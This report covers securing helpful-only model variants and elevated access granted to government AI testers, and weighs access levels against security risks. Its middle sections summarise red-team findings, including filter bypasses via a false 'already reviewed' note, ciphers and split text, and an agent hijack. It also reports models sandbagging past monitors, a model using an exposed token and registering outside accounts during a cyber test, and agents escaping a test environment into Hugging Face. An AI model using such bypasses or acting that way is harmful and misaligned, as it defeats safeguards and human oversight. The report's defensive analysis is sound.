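# Securing the safeguard-free models and special access given to government AI testers

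## Why governments test models without safeguards

Several governments now test the most capable AI models, called frontier models, for abilities that could do great harm, mainly helping with chemical or biological weapons or with breaking into computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the best known of these testers. Developers often give them a model before its release, and often a version that answers requests the public version refuses. Testers may also get higher usage limits or internal documents. Elevated access means any such permission that ordinary customers lack, and it is valuable to people other than testers.

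### What a test measures with the safeguards on, and with them off

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers build some of them into the model by training it to refuse. They can also add filters, which are separate programs (classifiers) that block dangerous requests or answers while the model runs, and ban the accounts of people who keep making dangerous requests. A safeguard-free variant is a version of the model that lacks some or all of these safeguards.

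If a tester asks the public version of a model how to make a nerve agent and the model refuses, the tester learns only that the safeguards caught that question in that wording. The tester doesn't learn whether the model could have given a working answer, which matters because people do get past safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways they do it: jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying), services that let customers retrain a model on their own data, and theft of the model by outsiders or staff.

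Models can be tested with or without their safeguards, also called mitigations. A post-mitigation test uses the public version of a model to estimate the harm someone could do with it. A pre-mitigation test uses a version that refuses nothing, to estimate the harm someone could do after getting past every safeguard. Nobody can try every jailbreak, so a post-mitigation result is only a lower bound on the harm. Testers also can't be sure they have drawn out everything a model can do, so the pre-mitigation result is approximate too.

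(The name "pre-mitigation" suggests an earlier stage of the model that the developer could take off the shelf. A developer that trains refusal together with everything else has no such stage, and has to make a model without refusals on purpose, by one of several methods. Developers call the result "helpful-only".)

Tests can't reliably measure a model's abilities if its safeguards are only partly removed. Meta once published cyber evaluations of models it described as running without guardrails. Bowen and colleagues point out that those models still refused requests, so readers couldn't tell whether a model failed a task because it refused or because it lacked the ability.

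In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues measured the difference between the two kinds of test. They gave four models the chemistry questions from WMDP-Chem, which are a proxy for dangerous knowledge but mild enough not to trigger filters. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

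| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% or less: under 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | under 15% |

Developers have long since replaced all four models, but the figures still show what each test misses. On compliance alone, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro look alike, because each complied with under 15% of the dangerous requests. The chemistry scores show that o1 would be the most useful of the three to a poisoner if the safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues set thresholds of 60% correct and 20% compliance, which they admit are arbitrary. By those thresholds, o1 looks safe to offer over a controlled connection, provided nobody steals its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which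 anyone with a copy can run without the developer).

Outside researchers don't have access to models without safeguards, so they are limited to tame questions. Exam questions can show that a model knows certain facts, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it could guide a novice through a synthesis and fix problems along the way. Testers can't find that out while the safeguards are working.

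Some developers run safeguard-free tests themselves. The argument for letting a government run them too is that someone else should be able to check the developer's claims. For this reason, Bowen and colleagues recommend giving government institutes pre-mitigation models under "strict security protocols", though they don't specify those protocols.

### Who the testers are, and what the law gives them

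The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cannot make a developer hand over a model and works by agreement. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and reports that both companies provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Those details would help an attacker even without access to the model, since they describe what the attacker has to get around.

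A committee of MPs wants a legal basis for government access to AI models. It lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in UK law, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee proposes a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of safety claims and halt risky training. For now, each company applies its own safety thresholds and judges whether its systems meet them. In October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

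CAISI is in much the same legal position. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency, and tests models under agreements that developers choose to sign. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the federal government. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government may take part in the tests. A developer that grants access to CAISI may therefore also be granting it to people from agencies with which it has no direct agreement.

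Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. It can do so either to check whether a provider complies with the Act, when the documents it has already requested are insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

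Article 92 doesn't mention safeguards, so whether access to "the model" includes a version without safeguards is open to interpretation. Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Bowen and colleagues cite a second draft of the Code under which developers would have reported a model's risk both with and without mitigations.

Whether access is voluntary also affects its security. A developer that grants access by agreement can set conditions on who logs in and from where, and can end access if the tester breaks them. A developer that receives an Article 92 request has much less bargaining power. It relies mostly on Article 78, which requires the authorities to use adequate cybersecurity measures to protect what they obtain.

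### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

The American arrangements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include the other frontier developers.

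On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which renegotiated earlier partnerships. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST also said that developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with "reduced or removed safeguards", and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. In early 2025, by contrast, Bowen and colleagues found that government and third-party testers mostly assessed models with the safeguards on, possibly because they had no access to other versions.

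NIST's phrase "reduced or removed" could describe anything from a model with one filter switched off to a model that refuses nothing, and NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations used such models. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the tests will take place in classified environments, but NIST wrote only that the agreements allow for this.

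Four weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It creates a second route for unreleased models to reach the government, with a leading role for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The NSA's director determines which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

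The order makes the government's access subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, so its drafters considered that an official might leak or misuse a model. But it leaves the content of those requirements to a framework that agencies were to design with developers. It also includes the standard clause that it creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a developer whose model leaked from a government office would have to rely on some other law or on a contract.

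Outsiders have not been able to check what the White House's voluntary AI testing framework requires. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished some weeks later, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside party to catch errors.

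Testing may also be less voluntary than the text of the order implies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and a company that knows this may feel less free to decline a testing request.

In the second half of 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still part of NIST and still works on evaluations, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In October, The Information reported that the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the center's staff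 had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the same story, which ran in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the center has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That budget also has to cover security for elevated access, unless the developer or another agency pays for it.

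In the most recent American development, the White House met on 3 December with signatories of a voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither commitment gives government testers new access or a new duty to protect the models and access they already have.

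### Hosted access and possession of the weights

A developer can let a tester use a model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's machines. The tester sends a request over a connection, together with a credential (a key, token or login that proves who is asking), and the developer's servers run the model and return the answer. The developer can log the requests, limit their number and cancel the credential. With possession, the tester holds a copy of the weights and runs it on its own hardware, where the developer has none of these controls.

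The difference between having access to a model and having its weights matters most after a theft. The developer can cancel a stolen credential once it notices the theft, but a thief with the weights can keep using the model indefinitely and pass on copies. The developer's filters do not come with the weights, because they are separate programs on its servers, and account bans have no effect because running the weights requires no account. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the thief can remove it with further training, or skip that step if the stolen model is a safeguard-free variant. The Commons committee heard evidence that some models cannot be reliably recalled once copies have spread.

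Hosted testing therefore prevents the worst loss, at least on the tester's side, so a developer has good reason to insist on it. Classified testing complicates this because classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet. A model used there probably has to run on machines inside the network, or on a cloud service built for classified work. The developer might operate those machines itself or hand over the weights, and NIST's announcement does not specify which. A developer asked to support such a test would do well to get the answer in writing before anything else.

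Testing access carries risks even when the model's weights stay with the developer. An outsider can steal a tester's credential, or a member of the testing staff can use a valid login for personal purposes. An intruder can reach the developer's systems through the tester's connection, and the government can use its testing access for other purposes. Cancelling a credential blocks further requests, but an attacker keeps any answers already saved. Stored test records are also a target. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

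The access that makes a test informative is also the access an attacker would want. A tester looking for the worst a model can do wants no refusals, no filters, a high limit on requests and an early start, and so does someone who means to use the model for harm. A developer can lower the risk by giving testers less access, but this makes the test less informative. If the developer puts a filter back in place, the tester is again measuring the filter rather than the model. With a low cap on requests, the tester may miss an ability that shows up only after many attempts, and a test that starts on release day comes too late to affect the release.

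## Deciding which model versions and permissions to grant

A developer might respond to a request for "a model without safeguards" by running a separate set of weights for the tester, changing a setting on the tester's account, or handing over documents about how the safeguards work. These options differ in how much they help a test and in what remains after it ends, so the developer and tester should agree on exactly what the tester will get before they discuss how to protect it.

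### What testers receive, and what stays behind

A helpful-only model is a separate set of weights. Developers produce it through post-training, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Post-training is the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into one that follows instructions. The developer has to store these weights and run them on servers. It can shut down the servers after the test, but anyone who gets into the storage can still copy the weights until somebody deletes them.

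In July 2026 Anthropic reported a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. The test needed a helpful-only version because the fully trained model refused the tasks. The helpful-only version fell well short of running a campaign on its own. Anthropic already had this version for its own testing. When a developer has already built such a version, giving a government access adds a new route to an existing danger.

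A base model, which hasn't been through post-training, also lacks refusals. But it hasn't learned to follow instructions either, so testing it is a less accurate way to measure what a user could do with the finished product.

A developer can turn off its filters for a single account without creating new weights. Until somebody changes the setting back, it applies to anyone who holds the account's credential. The model keeps its refusal training, so a tester may still get refusals with the filters off. Developers can also turn off filters for one subject at a time. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 with the cyber filters disabled.

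Anthropic now offers a similar split to some customers. In June 2026, it described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners.

OpenAI has also trained a kind of refusal setting into the weights. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model, describes a way to make refusals more conservative for users flagged as high-risk, but describes no way to loosen them. A developer that trained the setting to loosen refusals as well could serve testers from the ordinary weights and would have no helpful-only copy to guard, but anyone who stole the ordinary weights would get the setting too.

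An unreleased checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, or the version the developer intends to release. The developer keeps it whether or not anyone outside tests it. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints, tightened access to them, monitored all the model's use of tools, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. A tester's connection should meet the same rules, or it becomes the weak point. Early checkpoints may also lack some of the finished model's refusal training, which would make them safeguard-free variants, even if unlabeled, that need the same protection.

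In fine-tuning, the tester uploads its own examples and the developer's servers train the model further on them. If nobody screens the examples, the tester can train the refusals away, so permission to fine-tune without screening is in effect permission to make a helpful-only model. Fine-tuning also leaves a new version of the model on the developer's machines, and a dataset that can be used to make another.

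A raised rate limit stays in the account's settings until someone lowers it. Meanwhile, a thief who gets into the account could use everything else it can reach at the higher rate.

Raw reasoning text is what a model writes to itself before it answers, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. Testers want the full text because it can reveal that a model failed a task on purpose (sandbagging). The text stays in the tester's transcripts after the test. Raw reasoning text is becoming less useful. OpenAI told its models to follow instructions about how they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. On reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform on tests when told to, without its monitors noticing, so clean reasoning text doesn't prove that a model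 tried its best.

A safeguard prototype is a filter or monitor that the developer hasn't released yet. The developer can switch it off when the test ends, but the testers still know its flaws, and some of those may remain in the released version. Internal policy documents describe which requests the filters should block. They are even harder to take back, because the developer can't revoke a document that someone has read or copied.

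### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave the two institutes

On 12 September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with AISI and CAISI. Both companies had reason to present the work as a success, but their accounts list the access they gave item by item.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mostly describes work on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against jailbreaks. Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of these filters, and models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers could build an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They used the helpful-only variants to score how harmful an answer was and to measure capability. Anthropic also gave them the design of its safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities,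 the specific requests its policy prohibits, and live scores from the filters.

With this access, the testers found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed a request could get it past the filter entirely. They also got around the filters by using ciphers and by splitting harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. They found universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across many dangerous requests, and built a system that automatically improved a weak jailbreak until it worked well. One of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix that one flaw. Anthropic credits the deep access for results like these but doesn't say which kind of access made each finding possible. A tester with only the public model might have made some of them.

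OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects that needed different access. In the first, CAISI looked for ordinary security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI got early access, which helped it understand how the product worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Nothing in its account suggests that CAISI used a safeguard-free variant.

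In the second project, which began in May 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of those safeguards, helpful-only variants "with certain guardrails removed", internal policy guidance, and the reasoning text of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off particular safeguards on request and disabled the system that bans accounts. AISI produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

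OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers wouldn't have had these resources, and that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without them. The results therefore show where the safeguards were weak, but not how quickly an outsider would have found the weaknesses.

### How much access other testers get

In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded the deepest access each company had given any outside tester. The entries come mostly from the companies' own survey answers and cover private evaluators as well as governments.

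| Developer | Deepest access for any outside tester | Longest continuous access before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro with filters off | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks |
| xAI | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over 5 weeks |
| Z.ai | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not given |

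Google DeepMind and xAI gave testers higher limits than customers but still capped them. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that has worked with an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, set no limits at all. The index has nothing on outside testers' access for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. For Anthropic it records that AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recently, Anthropic included a section on biological red-teaming with CAISI in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

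Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai also told the institute that they don't log or keep testers' prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI offers the same on request where it is technically feasible, and Anthropic uses similar settings. This keeps the tests secret from the developer, but only the tester has transcripts, so the developer has less evidence to work with if someone else starts using the account.

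Until recently, these arrangements had no common vocabulary. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels (AL), each including the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
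| AL1 | Requests and answers only, but with helpful-only variants, checkpoints, raw reasoning text and the option to switch filters off | System prompt, outline of the training data, how the filters work and perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Adds unscreened fine-tuning, control over how the model picks each word, the probabilities behind each choice, and the filters' responses | Adds tool configurations and detailed test methods | At least 20 working days |
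| AL3 | Adds the model's internal states, training signals and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as the minimum under the Code, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as experimental, though they acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than even AL1 calls for.

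The main argument for more access is that it reduces false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability the model has. A tester who can only send requests samples a tiny part of what a model might do, and the result depends heavily on how well the tester writes them. A tester who can also see the probability the model gave to each possible word can estimate performance directly and needs fewer samples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reach. Access to the model's internal states allows attacks that, in open models, have uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary requests missed entirely. More time also helps, because a tester with three weeks or less usually can't build new tests or repeat failed ones.

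Charnock and colleagues also warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack. AL1, the lowest of the three access levels, already includes helpful-only variants. The levels rank how deeply a tester can inspect a model, and misusing a model doesn't require inspecting it. An AL3 grant without the helpful-only variant or unscreened fine-tuning could be less useful to a criminal than an ordinary AL1 grant, although it would expose more of the developer's trade secrets. A developer that uses the levels to set security requirements should therefore check which items each grant includes.

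To limit the danger, Charnock and colleagues recommend least privilege (giving people only the access their task requires) and temporary accounts that are disabled automatically. They conclude that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. But they base this conclusion on practice in other industries, and they published it in January 2026, before OpenAI first rated a model, Astra, "Critical" for cyber capability. It is therefore weak support for granting AL2 on a model like Astra.

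### Granting the least that answers the question

OpenAI follows a rough version of least privilege. By default it gives outside assessors models intended for the public, and it provides helpful-only models or non-public information when a test requires them. Deciding what a test requires is harder. In the following procedure, the tester and the developer must work that out in writing.

1. Name the question. "Test the model for biological risk" is too vague to justify any particular grant. "Can the model help a novice fix a failed step in a protocol?" is specific enough.
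2. Pick the weakest variant that can answer it. Start with the public version, then try it with one filter off, and move to a helpful-only model only if refusals still get in the way. A small trial run shows whether they do.
3. Set the request limit from the planned number of runs, with a margin for mistakes.
4. Set an end date, and list what the developer must delete or switch back on that day.

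Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and had another model look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and half-hearted answers, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The tests had used the final model, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots. A tester could run the same check on a few dozen transcripts before asking for a more dangerous variant.

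If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an ability that works one time in 20. For an ability that works one time in 100, the tester needs 299, and 60 attempts would miss it more often than not. So the tester has to decide how rare a success would still matter before anyone can say whether a limit on attempts is too low.

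The first example is a biology capability test, which checks whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory work and correct errors. The public version is good enough for a first round of mild knowledge questions, and a model that does badly on those may not need further testing. A strong model will go on to realistic requests, which it will probably refuse even with the filters off, so that stage needs a helpful-only variant. The tester doesn't need help with hacking, so the cyber filter can stay on. The tester also doesn't need internet access, policy documents or prototypes. If there are 40 tasks, each with 59 attempts of ten requests, the test needs 23,600 requests. Adding a margin of half brings that to about 35,000, or around 1,800 a day over 20 working days.

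A test in a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into, might ask whether the model can take over a small, badly secured network once inside. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes AISI's judgment that Claude Opus 5 could attack networks of that kind. Testing should start with the ordinary model and the cyber filter turned off for one account, the setup OpenAI described for AISI's range test of GPT-5.6 Sol. A helpful-only variant is justified only if the model refuses requests in the trial run. The request limit has to be much higher than for biology, because a model working as an agent sends a request for every step. Three networks, with 59 attempts at each and 500 requests per attempt, require 88,500 requests, or about 133,000 with the same margin.

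Internet access for a cyber range needs its own justification. AISI allowed it in the July test so the models could download tools as a human attacker would. GPT-5.6 Sol then used a GitHub token (a credential for a code-hosting service) that another developer's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside companies. AISI hadn't told the models how they could and couldn't use the internet. Internet access and lowered safeguards might each have been reasonable alone. OpenAI later said it would review how it assesses requests for each.

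A filter red-team, which tests whether attackers can get dangerous answers past the safeguards, needs nearly the opposite access. The model it attacks should have all its safeguards on, including any prototypes. Account bans should be off, because the testers will trigger them constantly, but the developer should count the flags to see when it would have banned a real attacker. Policy documents and live filter scores help testers find flaws faster, but they also give testers knowledge that outsiders lack. It makes sense to withhold them at first, to learn what an outsider could do, and provide them later to find as many flaws as possible. Testers may want to compare an answer they extracted with a helpful-only model's answer to judge whether it is dangerous. The developer could run those comparisons itself and return only the scores.

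The developer can't calculate a limit for this test in advance, because the test partly measures how many attempts an attack takes. A weekly allowance that the developer renews is more practical. OpenAI's work with AISI ran from May until the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, too long for a single grant, so access to each prototype should end when the next one replaces it. Working jailbreaks for a product that the public uses remain after the grant ends, and they stay dangerous until the developer fixes the flaws.

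### When a narrow grant spoils the test

One objection to "least access" is that developers can use it to weaken tests they don't want. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, agree that access should be proportional to an audit's scope and to how much confidence people want in the result. But they note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A developer that sets an audit's scope therefore also decides how much access is proportional to it.

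This happened after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand. These terms would look like a well-defined, narrow grant on paper, but they didn't let the researchers query the main model involved, and they let OpenAI redact non-public information from the report.

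A developer can also shape results through its contracts. Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts require outside assessors to submit publications for its approval and treat the outputs of unreleased models as its confidential information. Approval has a security purpose, because a report can reveal a jailbreak, but it also lets the developer decide whether readers learn that the test was too small. These terms come from agreements with assessors whom OpenAI offers to pay, and its terms with governments may differ.

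Restrictions on access sometimes have nothing to do with the test. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. AISI had already gone without Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the US received. By October the UK had regained access, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports, and AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether this would last, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that anyone relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

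The objection is strongest when the developer writes the question, or when the tester can't get more access after finding something worrying. Both problems are simple to fix. The tester should write the question and the run plan, and the developer should give written reasons for anything it refuses. The two sides can also agree in advance on a result that triggers wider access, such as a single success on a task the model failed in every earlier attempt. The tester should also publish what access it had along with its findings. A reader who knows the tester made only 60 attempts can work out what it might have missed.

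The objection is much weaker when the withheld access isn't relevant to the question being tested. For example, leaving the cyber filter on doesn't hinder a biology tester.

One kind of access may also substitute for another. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, varying each network's size, query limit and access to the audited model's internals. More queries and a larger network helped more than internal access in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false answer. In detecting lies in four large language models, the first layer of internal access mattered most, and queries and size helped a little. So a developer that refuses to show a model's internals can sometimes compensate by allowing more queries. But two of the three experiments used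 small classifiers built for the purpose, and none measured dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about such substitutions, pointing out that a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on a certain trigger, is very hard to find through requests alone.

Granting only the minimum access needed works worst when nobody can specify in advance what a test is looking for, as in a search for hidden behaviour or unforeseen abilities. Testers doing this work need a broad grant, probably including access to the model's internals, so the protection has to come from where and how the test takes place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that some developers may grant deeper access to evaluators who work on site. That would keep the most sensitive material in the developer's building, but it would also put the testers in much the same position as the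 three researchers at OpenAI, unless they had agreed beforehand that they could choose their own questions.

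## Estimating what an attacker would gain

Anyone who gets into a tester's account can do whatever the tester is allowed to do with the model, so how much protection the account needs depends on what an attacker would gain. An attacker could use the model without its safeguards, copy its abilities into another model, steal the records of its weaknesses, or use the tester's access to get into the developer's own systems. These attract different people, and preventing one can leave the others possible.

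### Who would want the access, and what for

Criminals, state hacking groups, and anyone planning a chemical or biological attack without a trained scientist are the most likely to want direct use of a safeguard-free variant. Some of them may already have authorized access to one. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* raises this worry about developers' own researchers, who often use helpful-only variants in evaluations, and it applies equally to a government's testing staff.

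AISI's latest results give an idea of how much help a thief could get. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed its hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building and which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours with no human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models ran without safeguards, as they would for a thief with a tester's account. The simulated company had no security staff, so a real company might have caught the attack. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, and it saw both models do original security research, which it hadn't seen in earlier models.

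Competitors are more interested in distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to give it some of the same abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) ran more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the firms they accuse, though Anthropic gives some evidence, such as request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

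Those campaigns used fraudulent customer accounts, so they had to work for things that testers are given. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Testers sometimes get the raw reasoning text. They also get unreleased models, which copiers clearly want. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic recognises distillation partly by large numbers of similar requests aimed at one ability, and capability tests produce the same pattern. A developer that exempts a tester from its usual monitoring for that reason would miss a thief sending similar requests with the tester's access.

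Records of a model's weaknesses would appeal to foreign intelligence services and to people who want to misuse the public product but can't break its safeguards themselves. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators learn how to bypass safeguards and where the classifiers are weak, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. They add that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A government tester also holds records on several developers. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

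A path into the developer's systems would mostly interest states that want the weights or the training methods, and criminals who want something to hold for ransom. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar attack on another industry. In August 2025, thieves stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. They used the tokens to copy large amounts of data, then searched it for more credentials, including keys to cloud accounts. A tester's connection is similar to Drift's because the developer's systems trust it, but the developer doesn't control the computers at the other end. An intruder could do much less with a login that only sends requests to a model than with one that also opens a document store or a fine-tuning service.

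### RUSI's taxonomy of risks

The RUSI report, published in May 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to rate these dangers. Hurel and colleagues sort them into seven risks and one outcome and name the attackers they expect for each.

| Risk | What happens | Expected attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation | States, competitors |
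| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | States, criminals, competitors, insiders |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor | States, criminals, competitors, insiders |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model | States, criminals |
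| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | None |
| Credential compromise | Someone obtains a tester's credentials, for example by phishing | States, criminals |
| Access persistence | Access stays active after the agreed period and someone exploits it | States, criminals, compromised evaluators |
| Weaponisation (the outcome) | Someone uses the model's abilities to do harm | States, criminals |

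Their example of accidental exposure is the closest to the access given to government testers. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues then rate each kind of access against each risk in their Access–Risk Matrix. High means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access meaningfully helps, and low means it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks combinations they left unrated.

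| Kind of access | Theft | Recon-struction | Manip-ulation | Safety bypass | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, write | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
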